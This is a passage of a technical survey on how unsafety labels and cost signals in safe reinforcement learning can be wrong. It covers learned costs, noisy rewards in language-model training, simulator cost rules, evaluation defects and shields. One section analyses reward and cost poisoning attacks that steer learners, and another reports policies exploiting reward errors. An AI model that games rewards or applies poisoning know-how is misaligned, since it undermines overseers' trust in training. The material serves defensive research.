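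Gallego did not test misses or delay, and expects misses to do more harm because they leave blind spots. One comparison run came close to testing misses, because the agent received the message "No safety warnings" after every episode, whatever it had done, which amounts to a miss rate of 100%. The agent ended up unsafe in four of the five games, and in Side Effects it wrote itself a rule against the safe detour. The study has no results for miss rates between 0 and 100%.

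### Wrong comparisons in a learned cost

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained policies with a Lagrange multiplier on a cost that nobody had written down. A labeller compares two trajectories, picks the safer one, and also marks each as safe or unsafe overall. From these answers a network learns a cost for every step. If C(τ) is the total learned cost of a trajectory τ, training assumes that the labeller prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

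σ(C(τ₂) − C(τ₁))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal costs give 50%, and if τ₂ costs 2 more than τ₁, the labeller prefers τ₁ with a probability of 88%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The safe and unsafe marks fix the zero point. Training pushes the total below 0 for trajectories marked safe and above 0 for those marked unsafe, so the budget on the learned scale is 0.

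Even perfect labels can produce the wrong constraint. Suppose nine of the delivery robot's trips have a true cost of 10 each, and a tenth costs 300 because one collision leads to several more. The average is 39, well above a budget of 25. A cost model that assigns 40 to the tenth trip ranks every pair of trips correctly and puts every trip on the correct side of the budget. But its average is only 13, so the constraint does not push the learner to change its policy.

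To counter this, Li and colleagues add what they call a dead zone. Training pushes the learned costs of trajectories marked unsafe above a margin δ instead of just above zero, which stretches the upper end of the cost range. The margin needs tuning. On a task where a robot drives to goals among hazards, with a cost budget of 20, the final policy's true cost was 28.1 with no margin, 18.5 with a margin of 1 and 16.5 with a margin of 2. Return fell slightly as the margin grew.

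On the same task, a cost model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the policy it produces. The rows below compare training on three costs learned from correct labels with training on the true cost. Accuracy is the share of trajectories that the cost model correctly classifies as within or over budget.

| Cost used in training | Accuracy | True cost of the policy (budget 20) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
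| True cost | – | 20.7 | 23.5 |
| Learned, with dead zone | 87% | 18.5 | 23.4 |
| Learned, without dead zone | 85% | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| Learned by the method of Chirra and colleagues | 83% | 8.2 | 5.8 |

In a harder task with a cost budget of 40, the model without a dead zone was slightly more accurate than the model with one (82% against 80%), but its policy had a true cost of 50.8, compared with 37.5 for the other model's policy.

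Li and colleagues therefore also measured how far the distribution of learned costs for whole trajectories was from the true one. They used the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount the learned costs would have to shift to match the true distribution, with large shifts counting for more. They then made a share of the preference labels wrong and measured the distance again, in the robot task and in a simulated highway task with a blocked road.

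| Wrong preference labels | Robot, with dead zone | Robot, without | Highway, with dead zone | Highway, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

They attribute the difference between the tasks to structure. A highway has lane lines and minimum distances between vehicles, which limit what the costs can look like even if some labels are wrong. The robot moves on an open plane with few such limits. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment varied the amount of structure while keeping the rest of a task the same.

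The figures without a dead zone fit this explanation poorly. The distance is in units of cost, so relative growth compares tasks with different cost scales more fairly. At 30% noise, the distance without a dead zone had grown by similar factors in the two tasks, 1.9 in the robot task and 1.7 on the highway. With the dead zone, the factors were 4.9 and 1.6. Much of the contrast between the tasks therefore comes from the dead zone's large initial advantage in the robot task, which had disappeared at 30% noise.

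The distance also cannot show whether a robot trained on the noisy cost would take too many risks or be too cautious. With correct labels, a policy with a distance of 42.7 went about 7 over budget, while the policy from Chirra and colleagues' method, with a distance of 68.1, stayed about 12 under. During policy training, the algorithm adjusts δ to bring the predicted share of unsafe trajectories closer to the labelled share. If the errors also reached the safe and unsafe marks, this adjustment would push the robot towards caution. For example, if 10% of trajectories are unsafe and 30% of the marks are wrong, the labelled share is 34%, so δ would tend to rise. Li and colleagues report no returns or true costs for policies trained on the noisy labels, so the effect on behaviour remains unmeasured.

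### Wrong answers in language-model training

Researchers have run many more experiments on rewards for training language models in mathematics and programming. In mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with a stored reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match. Some early results suggested that this training hardly needs correct references. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained only on wrong references came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on correct ones.

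Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sampled 20 of those supposedly wrong references and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original data listed only one, and sometimes the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in another notation. They then did a full check using language models and manual inspection, removed 16.4% of the data, and trained again on the remaining 12,769 problems. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems was now 9 percentage points below that of a model trained on correct references. Training on the wrong references did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format.

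The loss, averaged over five tests, grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang conclude that there is no safe noise threshold. But the lowest noise rate they tested was 10%, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at 1% or 0.1%, the false-alarm rates that determine whether a tight safety budget is workable.

The type of error matters for interpreting this result. The wrong references were mistakes the same base model had made earlier, so it was already inclined to give those answers. With these references, it collected 149% more reward in training than with correct ones, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang tried five modified training algorithms with half of the references wrong, and none made up the loss, even though one was given the true error rates. When they replaced the references with random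 numbers, which the model had no tendency to produce, the model's accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its level before training.

They also studied annotation errors that had not been introduced on purpose. In a sample of 600 questions that ask for a database query, 372 had faulty annotations. Correcting them raised accuracy after training by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. An algorithm designed for noisy rewards did not reliably help here either.

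In their survey, Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict between studies comes from mixing different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Errors that the policy can trigger can make its real performance stall or collapse. Errors that occur on particular inputs, and that the policy cannot trigger, tend to reduce accuracy slowly or do little harm. For example, incomplete tests that passed some wrong programs inflated the training reward but left accuracy on other tests unchanged, and the problem did not grow over 800 training steps.

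A policy also won't learn to exploit an error unless doing so earns enough reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a planted error that rewarded wrong answers containing a certain trigger, but only half the time. The model did not learn to use it. Policies also learn to avoid false rejections. When a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, the model switched to Chinese.

The survey's conclusions come from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are grouped. In one study, flipping the rewards of whole groups of answers at rates of up to 15% lowered scores by less than 2 points, whereas flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

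### Which lessons apply to rare dangers

The example of routes A and B suggests that the distinction between errors a policy can and cannot exploit should also apply to unsafety labels. The failure of noise correction on the model's own mistakes is relevant too, because such corrections assume the same error rates everywhere, and a detector that is weak at particular junctions breaks that assumption.

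The error rates that the language models in these experiments tolerated do not carry over to agents with a safety budget. If the budget is 25 flagged steps per 1,000, false alarms on 2.5% of safe steps already use it up. The language models had no such budget, so they could improve as long as right answers received more reward on average than wrong ones.

Repetition reduces the effect of reward errors when training language models, but robots may not get that repetition. Zhu and Kang had the model answer each question 16 times per update, and independent errors in the 16 rewards partly average out. A robot may encounter a child stepping out from behind a van only once in months of driving. If the detector misses that event, the learner has no second label to offset the error.

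### When an attacker can steer the learner

Unlike random errors, errors chosen by an attacker can steer an agent towards a particular policy. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) analyses such attacks on Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated long-run cost of each action in each state and learns to choose the action with the lowest estimate. The agent's only objective is to minimise cost, with no separate reward and no set limit on cost. The attacker replaces true costs with false ones, always using the same false value for the same state and action, which makes the attack hard to detect.

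They prove that the table still settles on fixed values, and that

largest error in the table ≤ largest falsification / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before it. With γ = 0.99, falsifying every cost by 0.01 can shift the long-run estimates by up to 1. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, name this result "No Butterfly Effect" and prove a similar bound for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the long-run cost of a fixed policy.

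A small error in the table can still change the robot's behaviour a lot. If two routes have almost the same long-run cost, a tiny falsification can reverse their ranking and send the robot down the other one. Huang and Zhu calculate how far the true table is from the nearest table that would produce the attacker's chosen policy. If the largest falsification is smaller than 1 − γ times that distance, the attack must fail.

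Larger falsifications succeed only if they change the costs in the right direction. The paper gives the exact condition: in every state, under the false costs, taking any other action once and then returning to the attacker's policy must cost more than following that policy throughout. An attacker who knows the environment can search for the smallest falsification that meets this condition, and standard software can find it when size is measured by the usual sum of squares.

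An attacker doesn't need access to every state. By controlling the costs on a single bridge, an attacker can make every route across it seem high-cost, which changes the robot's choices several streets earlier. Huang and Zhu give a condition under which an attacker who controls the costs in only some states can make the agent learn a chosen policy, whatever the true costs are elsewhere. The condition depends only on the discount factor and on how actions lead from one state to another, but it assumes the attacker can make the false costs as large as necessary.

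Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who can vary the falsification over time. This attacker can change each reward by at most Δ. The outcome depends on the gap in long-run value between the best action in a state and the alternatives. Whatever the attacker does, Q-learning eventually finds the correct policy if

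Δ < (1 − γ) × smallest gap / 2

and the attacker can impose the chosen policy if

Δ > (1 + γ) × largest gap to overcome / 2

If γ is 0.9 and every gap is 2, attacks must fail below 0.1 and can succeed above 1.9. Between those values, the outcome depends on the task.

How quickly an attack works depends on what the attacker can observe. If the attacker changes rewards by a fixed rule, the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with the number of states, because the agent may take very long to reach the states that matter. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who watches the agent's table as it changes can lead the agent to those states, so the number of steps grows only polynomially. This faster attack requires a larger Δ and few target states. As a defence, they suggest designing rewards with large gaps between the best action and the rest.

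These guarantees offer little protection to a learner with unsafety labels, because they cover only small changes and a flipped label changes the cost by a full unit. If the learner subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, one flip changes the combined signal by λ. With γ = 0.99 and a smallest gap of 2, the guarantee covers changes below 0.01, so it would apply only if λ were below 0.01. An attacker may instead be limited to flipping a few labels. Huang and Zhu note that minimising the number of falsified entries makes the attacker's task a combinatorial search, which they leave unsolved.

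A safety budget can also remove the gaps on which the guarantees depend. With correct labels, the best policy in the earlier example used routes A and B half the time each. This mixture requires a multiplier of 2/3, which makes each route worth about 73.3 after subtracting the weighted cost (100 − 2/3 × 40 for A, 80 − 2/3 × 10 for B). The gap between them is therefore zero, and even the smallest falsification can change which route is chosen. The same tie arises whenever the best policy within the budget has to mix two options, so designing larger gaps into the reward would not prevent it. The proofs do not cover a learner whose multiplier changes during training, which might correct some of the damage or add to it.

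## Cost signals computed by simulators

Simulators supply the correct labels for experiments on noise, and they also produce the labels in most benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. These labels contain no random errors, because a few lines of code compute the cost from the simulator's record of every object. But a designer decides what the code counts as unsafe, so a label that describes the simulation exactly can still be a misspecified measure of danger.

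### How the code produces a label

At each step, the simulator moves every object forward by a fraction of a second and records which ones touch. The cost code then reads the result. The tasks in Safety Gym's successor, described in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), use several kinds of rule. Some depend on contact, so the robot incurs a cost if it touches a pillar, or if it touches or moves a vase. Others depend on a boundary, such as a wall the robot can drive through but should not cross.

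A hazard zone is a disc on the floor. Safety-Gymnasium gives the cost inside it as

unit cost × (radius − distance from the centre)

If a disc has a radius of 0.2 and a unit cost of 1, a robot halfway to the centre receives a cost of 0.1. If the environment outputs only 0 or 1, as Safety Gym did by default, a robot that crosses the edge receives the same cost as one that stops in the middle. The disc has no physical effect on the robot. When Tetteh and Fleming raised such discs from 2 to 60 centimetres and repeated the same actions, the robot followed exactly the same path through them.

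In Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, the agent receives a cost of 1 for every step it spends above a speed threshold. The threshold is half the top speed the agent reached after training, so it depends on how fast the agent can run, not on how much harm it could do at that speed.

A simulator can also measure how close the robot is to danger. In one simulated car task, *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) subtracts a required safe distance from the distance to the nearest obstacle. A positive result means the car is farther away than required, and a negative one marks a violation and gives its size.

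### Cost rules in benchmark tasks

Safety-Gymnasium's driving tasks include a short race and a longer Formula One track. MetaDrive is a separate simulator that generates roads and traffic. The table combines the speed rule above with rules from Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, *Race* and *FormulaOne* pages and MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*.

| Task | A step has a cost if the agent | The rule ignores |
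|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 2 | Is in one of ten hazard zones, or touches or moves one of ten vases | A pass just outside a zone |
| Velocity | Exceeds the speed limit | Falling over |
| Race, level 1 | Is in one of seven hazard zones, or touches a wall | The speed of an impact |
| FormulaOne, level 2 | Touches the track wall or one of 200 barriers | Near misses and the speed of an impact |
| MetaDrive | Leaves the road, or hits a vehicle or an object | Near misses and the speed of an impact |

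Each of MetaDrive's three conditions has a default cost of 1, so hitting a traffic cone incurs the same cost as a head-on crash. The code checks the conditions in order and stops at the first one that applies, so hitting a car while off the road still incurs a cost of 1. MetaUrban simulates a setting much closer to the delivery robot's pavement. Its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* also lists a cost of 1 each for hitting a vehicle, a person or an object such as a cone.

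Robot models trained for homes use safety categories that cover more than a contact flag does. SafeVLA, a 2025 method, applies a Lagrange multiplier to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. According to Tayal and Nambi, its safety categories are corners, dangerous equipment, blind spots, fragile objects and critical situations. Somebody still had to write this list, and a wet floor, for instance, does not clearly fit any of the five categories. In their comparison on a simulated household navigation task, SafeVLA reduced the average cost per episode from 13.2 to 1.82.

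### Hazards that nobody coded

In Safety-Gymnasium, each type of object has a setting that determines whether it can produce a cost, and the setting is off by default. If a designer adds a hazardous object and forgets to turn the setting on, the agent can hit it without incurring a cost. Collisions with the vase in the first constrained Goal task also add no cost, a deliberate choice that Safety-Gymnasium kept. Vases do add a cost at level 2, so the same collision counts as safe in one version of the task and unsafe in the next.

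MetaDrive has a more serious gap. Its documentation lists a cost of 1 for hitting a person, but the standard driving environment's cost function, printed below that list, does not check for that. If a scene running this code contained pedestrians, the cost for hitting one would be 0 unless the car also left the road or hit something else.

The FormulaOne documentation lists a cost for touching the wall at level 0, which has no barriers. But Tetteh and Fleming's *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes wall contact at that level as incurring no cost, and every method trained there had a recorded cost of exactly zero. Anyone who relies on a benchmark's safety score therefore needs to check the code that computed it.

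### Cost that starts at contact

Under a contact rule, a car heading for a barrier incurs no cost until it hits the barrier. The agent can still learn to brake earlier, because its cost critic learns to predict future cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of 1 per collision, a collision that is certain to happen in 40 steps adds about 0.67 to the predicted cost. But the critic can learn this only after the agent has had enough collisions, because near misses incur no cost.

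There is a reasonable argument for leaving near misses out of the cost, but it applies only if the simulator is as unpredictable as the road. The argument comes from highway-env, another driving simulator. Its designers deliberately keep the reward simple and do not reward a safe following distance. They expect agents to learn to keep one because the car in front could brake at any time. A barrier in FormulaOne never moves, so passing it at two centimetres is as safe as passing it at two metres. A real car's sideways position varies around its planned path. If the standard deviation were five centimetres, a car that planned to pass two centimetres from the barrier would hit it on about a third of passes.

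Tayal and Nambi compared contact labels with graded labels from an image model. Their method trains a policy for reward where a critic predicts it can stay safe, and for safety elsewhere. Success means reaching the goal without any violation.

| Simulated task | Success, contact labels | Success, graded labels | Cost, contact labels | Cost, graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
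| Household navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

They argue that contact labels carry information only at the collision boundary, so the method switches to safety training too early and the robot does less of its task. The first and last rows fit this explanation: with contact labels, success is much lower and cost is lower. Contact labels made little difference in household navigation and increased success in household fetching. They can make a robot too cautious, but these results do not show that they usually do.

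### Steps instead of severity

FormulaOne runs at 25 steps per second and assigns a cost of 1 for each step the car is in contact with a wall. With a budget of 25, a car that scrapes slowly along a wall for one second uses the whole budget, while a car that hits the wall at full speed and bounces off on the next step uses only 1. The total also depends on the step rate, so the same scrape would incur a cost of 50 at 50 steps per second.

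The meaning of the cost also depends on whether crashing or leaving the road ends the episode. MetaDrive lists both among the events that do. If they do end it, no trip can cost more than 1, the average cost is the share of trips that end this way, and a budget of 25 has no effect. Tetteh and Fleming let episodes continue, so the same code counted every step spent in contact or off the road. In a later set of their runs on the hardest setting, PPO-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 142 per trip.

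### Low cost on a track that nobody finished

Tetteh and Fleming also measured how far cars travelled on FormulaOne's level 2, where the route has seven stages. They evaluated 20 policies from six methods for 50 episodes each, and no car completed a stage in any of the 1,000 episodes. The table gives averages for the trained policies and leaves out one run that had saved only its untrained starting policy. CPO is another algorithm for solving CMDPs. The last three methods add a reward bonus from an image model to PPO-Lagrangian.

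| Method | Path length | Progress towards the goal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 5.69 | 2.29 | 342.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.47 | 1.05 | 85.8 |
| CPO | 2.23 | 0.53 | 38.9 |
| With image bonus | 1.91 | 0.57 | 21.6 |
| With image bonus and a multiplier term | 2.14 | 0.55 | 22.6 |
| The same, with the bonus scaled by confidence | 2.31 | 0.40 | 15.7 |

According to the coordinates in the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the two closest checkpoints are about 9.3 simulator units apart. Plain PPO moved the most, but in 40 seconds of simulated driving it covered only about a quarter of that distance towards its goal. The four methods with the lowest cost moved less than the untrained policy, which travelled 3.8 units.

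Across the six averages, cost correlated with path length (+0.978) and progress (+0.991). Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost largely reflected less movement. A ranking by cost alone would put the confidence-scaled method first, although it made the least progress.

PPO and PPO-Lagrangian account for most of the correlation between cost and path length, which makes it less conclusive. Among the other four methods, the correlation is about 0.1, although their costs differ by a factor of 2.5. Across the 950 episodes from trained policies, it is 0.38, so path length accounts for about 15% of the variation in cost. PPO also travelled about 2.5 times as far as the confidence-scaled method but had 22 times the cost. One likely reason is that a car pressed against a barrier incurs a cost on every step without travelling further. The constrained methods may therefore have learned some avoidance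 as well as moving less, but ranking the methods by cost cannot separate the two effects.

### How to tell avoidance from inactivity

A parked car never violates a contact rule, so a cost figure needs a measure of progress beside it. FormulaOne provides completed stages and distance covered, and MetaDrive's code records the share of the route completed. Tayal and Nambi use a success rate that combines progress and safety, counting an episode only if the robot reaches the goal without a violation.

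Averages can hide inactive episodes, so it helps to count them directly. On MetaDrive's hardest setting, Tetteh and Fleming compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that had the image bonus. The share of episodes with a cost above 100, which they call catastrophes, fell from 31.6% to 19.4% with the bonus. However, 28.6% of the episodes with the bonus had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% for plain PPO-Lagrangian. Excluding these episodes, the catastrophe rate is 33.3% for plain PPO-Lagrangian and 27.2% with the bonus, so the gap shrinks from about 12 points to 6. This correction is rough, because the inactive episodes may have been harder or easier than the rest.

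Inactivity can raise the return. By default, MetaDrive replaces the driving reward with −5 on any step when the car crashes or is off the road. A parked car would have a return of about 0, far better than either method. In the later runs, which Tetteh and Fleming reported in October 2026, the bonus improved the return from −623 to −460 and reduced the cost from 142 to 103. If those runs used the default penalties, adding back 5 for each unit of cost leaves 88 points for driving and arriving without the bonus, and 53 with it. In that case, the return rose because the cars received fewer penalties, even though the reward from driving and arriving fell.

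Researchers can also test avoidance more directly in a simulator. Because the simulator computes every distance, they can count how often the agent comes close to a hazard and how many of those approaches end without contact. These counts distinguish a skilled agent, which makes many approaches but few contacts, from an inactive one, which makes few approaches.

### Four defects in the evaluation

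A faulty test can produce a misleading safety score even when the labels are correct. In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming documented four defects in their own evaluation, which used Safety-Gymnasium, MetaDrive and the OmniSafe library. The defects affect which episodes researchers compare and how they interpret the results, but not what the simulator counts as unsafe.

- **Test scenarios repeated training ones.** The evaluation code divided each scenario number by the size of the training pool and used the remainder. With a pool of 10,000, test scenario 10,007 became training scenario 7, and a replay confirmed that the two were identical. The test could not show how the policy would drive on new roads.
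- **Traffic changed at every reset.** The same policy on the same numbered scenario met different traffic each time, and two runs differed on all 1,000 steps. Two policies "tested on the same scenario" could face different dangers. Turning off random traffic made the runs identical.
- **Replays depended on the hardware.** Five replays on the group of machines that produced the original runs matched them exactly. None of seven replays on other machines did.
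- **The logged return included the image bonus.** In nine FormulaOne runs, the bonus made up between 99.1% and 99.8% of the logged return.

The same researchers' earlier work shows the effect of these defects. In June, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reported that its method was the only one to combine a substantial return with a cost within budget on most FormulaOne runs. The logged return was about 32, but when the researchers tested the policies without the bonus in September, the return was 0.06.

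The June paper also reported that the catastrophe rate on supposedly unseen MetaDrive roads fell from 41% to 26% at the medium setting. It acknowledged that test scenarios could overlap with training ones and described a larger pool of 10,000 as the remedy. But the test numbers started at 10,000, so their remainders after division by the pool size started at 0, and the test roads still came from the training pool. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the evaluation with fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for each episode, the rates were 26% without the method and 28% with it. They also changed the trained policies and the number of episodes, so the difference can't be attributed to any single defect.

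Some of the variation in catastrophe rates would remain even with a perfect test. Two training runs of the same method with the same settings differed by 7 to 8 points at each MetaDrive difficulty level, so an improvement of that size could come from the random numbers used in training.

### From simulated cost to real hazards

Little measured evidence shows whether a policy with a low simulated cost is safe on a real robot or car. The September study used three simulated benchmarks, and Tetteh and Fleming state that its MetaDrive results do not measure transfer. Tayal and Nambi list tests on physical robots as a next step. Chane-Sane and colleagues ran their walking policies on a physical robot, but their figure for exceeded torque limits comes from simulation.

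The closest substitute is a test that changes the simulator's appearance. Tayal and Nambi recoloured objects and changed the lighting after training, without moving anything. On the wheeled-robot task, the SafeVLA policy's average cost rose from 14.6 to 22.6 with new colours and 22.7 with new lighting. The average cost of their own method rose from 6.9 to 7.8 with new colours and fell to 5.7 with new lighting, but reached 10.7 when both changed. In household fetching, SafeVLA's cost rose from 9.0 to 15.1 with new colours but fell slightly with new lighting. A policy that stays within its cost limit during training can therefore exceed it when only the appearance changes. The cost rule stayed the same throughout, so the test does not measure whether that rule matches real danger.

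To separate simulator errors from flaws in the cost rule, researchers would need three figures for the same policy: its cost in simulation, its cost under the same rule on a real pavement with tracked positions, and an independent record of injuries, damage and near misses. Suppose a delivery robot averages 5 time steps of contact per trip in simulation and 15 on the pavement. The difference would come from the simulator's physics, its images or the way its pedestrians behave. If most of the 15 steps are harmless brushes against hedges while cyclists regularly have to swerve, the rule is also flawed, because it counts harmless contact and leaves out near misses. A more realistic simulator could narrow the gap between simulated and real cost, but it would not fix the rule.

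Ji and colleagues expect that some training will have to happen in the real world, because simulators cannot reproduce all of its complexity, such as when people and machines share control. Outside a simulator, another detector has to provide the labels.

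## Shields as a source of unsafety labels

When a shield blocks an action, it in effect labels that action unsafe in that state, and it can do so before anything has gone wrong. Engineers can train a shield on people's decisions, but most shields calculate the danger from an explicit model of the environment. The calculation also needs a safety rule and a reading of the current state, and an error in the model, the rule or the reading produces wrong labels.

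### From a model to a list of allowed actions

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that builds a shield in a few steps. The user first supplies a model of the environment, with its states, actions and transition probabilities. The model needs only the features that matter for safety, so one for the delivery robot would include the distance to pedestrians but could leave out the address on the parcel. If other people or vehicles might do anything, the user can model them as opponents who always make the worst move for the robot.

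The user then writes the safety rule in a formal language, for example that the agent must never enter a lava square, or must not reach an unsafe state within the next 15 steps. For every state and action, a program called a probabilistic model checker computes the *risk*, which is the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows every action whose risk is no higher than a threshold the user sets. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one.

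The software computes the risks once, before training. While the agent runs, the shield only has to match each observation to a state in the model and look up the allowed actions.

### A slippery grid

In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. A simplified version shows what the threshold does. Lava lies along the southern edge of a grid. Row 1 is next to the lava, and the rows continue north without end. Whatever move the agent chooses, it slides one row south instead with probability 0.1.

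Let v be the probability that an agent that always heads north ever ends up one row below its starting row. Either it slides at once, or it climbs a row and later loses two, so

v = 0.1 + 0.9 v²

The smaller solution, v = 1/9, is the right one. An agent in row r has to lose r rows to reach the lava, so its lowest possible risk is vʳ. Going east has a risk of 0.9 vʳ + 0.1 vʳ⁻¹.

| Row | Risk of going north | Risk of going east | Risk of going south |
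|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.23% | 2.22% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.137% | 0.247% | 1.23% |
| 4 | 0.015% | 0.027% | 0.137% |

With a threshold of 1%, the agent may travel east along row 3 but not along row 2. With a threshold of 0.1%, it must stay in row 4 or higher. If it slides into row 2 under the 1% threshold, no action meets the threshold, and the shield sends it north.

Pranger and Könighofer used the same two thresholds on their own grid and averaged five training runs. With either shield, the agent earned high reward early in training and seldom fell into the lava. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

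### What a block tells the learner

A *pre-shield* gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses, so every action in the current state has a label. The learning algorithm must be able to restrict its choice to that list. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it isn't allowed, so it labels only the action the agent proposed. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that the replacements can bias learning.

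When a shield blocks an action, the agent receives the reward that follows the replacement action, with no penalty for the block itself. A designer who wants the agent to avoid blocks can subtract a penalty from the reward each time, or pass each block to a constrained learner as a cost of 1.

These labels are based on the estimated risk of an action, whereas a simulator's contact labels record what happened. With a 1% threshold, the shield labels going east in row 2 unsafe, although an agent that did so once and then headed north would avoid the lava 97.8% of the time. Counting each harmless outcome as a false alarm would therefore make the shield wrongly appear to be a bad detector. A fair test is to repeat the action many times and compare the share of violations with the computed risk.

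### A limit per action is not a limit per trip

Suppose the agent tries fifty times to move east along row 3, with the threshold at 1%. On each attempt, it has a 0.11% chance of sliding south and then reaching the lava before it can climb back. Over fifty attempts, that risk grows to 5.3%, even though the shield correctly approved every move.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, found the same gap in a common design called the δ-shield, which blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available but keeps no record of risks already taken. They also proved that closing the gap requires giving something up. In one example, a robot arrives at a left or a right crossing with equal probability. At either one it can wait or drive, and driving always causes a crash. If the limit is a 50% chance of a crash per trip, a policy may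 drive at one of the crossings but not at both.

A shield that monitors the robot at the left crossing gets no information about what the policy would have done at the right one. If it blocks the robot, it may interfere with a policy that meets the limit. If it is equally lenient at both crossings, it lets through a policy that always crashes. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct an environment where no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. A classical shield, which blocks any action that adds risk, does both when the limit is zero.

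Their own shield gives the agent less freedom in order to keep the guarantee. It begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds an action the agent would have taken, if the worst combination of allowed actions still meets the limit. The table gives results for agents trained only for reward. Each cell shows the chance of failure, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

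| Task | Limit | Classical shield | δ-shield | Shield of Heck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 10% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Serving requests on battery power | 5% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |

The δ-shield never intervened in the last two tasks, so as a detector it missed every danger. In the corridor, it was as strict as the classical shield, which blocked 98% of the agent's actions. Heck and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the model's probabilities are correct.

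### When the model has the wrong probabilities

If the agent on the slippery grid really slides with probability 0.2, twice what the shield assumes, v is 1/4 and the risk of going east in row 3 is 2.5%. The shield still computes a risk of 0.25%, a tenth of the true value, and allows the move.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities by repeating every action in every state of a simulator. The counts give a range for each probability, and the shield uses the most dangerous values within the ranges. If 100 moves on a tile produce no slide, a single 95% range of the kind used in the paper still extends up to 3.6%. A shield built on the observed frequency would treat the tile as free of slides. The method widens the ranges until there is 95% confidence that all of them contain the true probabilities. With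 that same confidence, every policy that obeys the shield meets the safety limit in the true environment.

The shield also tracks how much risk remains for the trip. With each action, the agent must declare how it would divide the remaining risk among the possible next states. For example, it could assign all the risk to the left crossing and none to the right. This declaration gives the shield the policy's plans for the crossing the agent does not reach, which an ordinary shield lacks. That is why Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can prove, under some assumptions, that their shield excludes no safe policy of the learned model, without contradicting the impossibility result.

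The tests covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Wherever the method could build a shield, the agent met the required safety level, although it earned little reward when samples were few. At small and moderate sample sizes, agents with shields based on observed frequencies often fell short of the safety level and often earned more reward. The safety figures come from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, that would be consistent with a true violation rate of 6%, so confidence in the method has to come mainly from the proof.

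Some probabilities change from trip to trip, as when a heavy parcel lengthens the delivery robot's braking distance. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that infers hidden properties, such as the parcel's weight, from the robot's latest movements. When a hazard is near, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and subtracts a margin from the predicted distance to the hazard. The margin comes from *conformal prediction*, which uses past prediction errors to set a bound that new errors should rarely exceed, here 2% of the time.

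They prove that the average share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε (1 − δ)

where δ is the 2% and ε depends on how often the shield fails to find a safe action. If it always finds one, the bound is 20 unsafe steps in 1,000. If it fails 10% of the time, the bound rises to 118. The proof assumes that the conformal margin holds at its stated rate.

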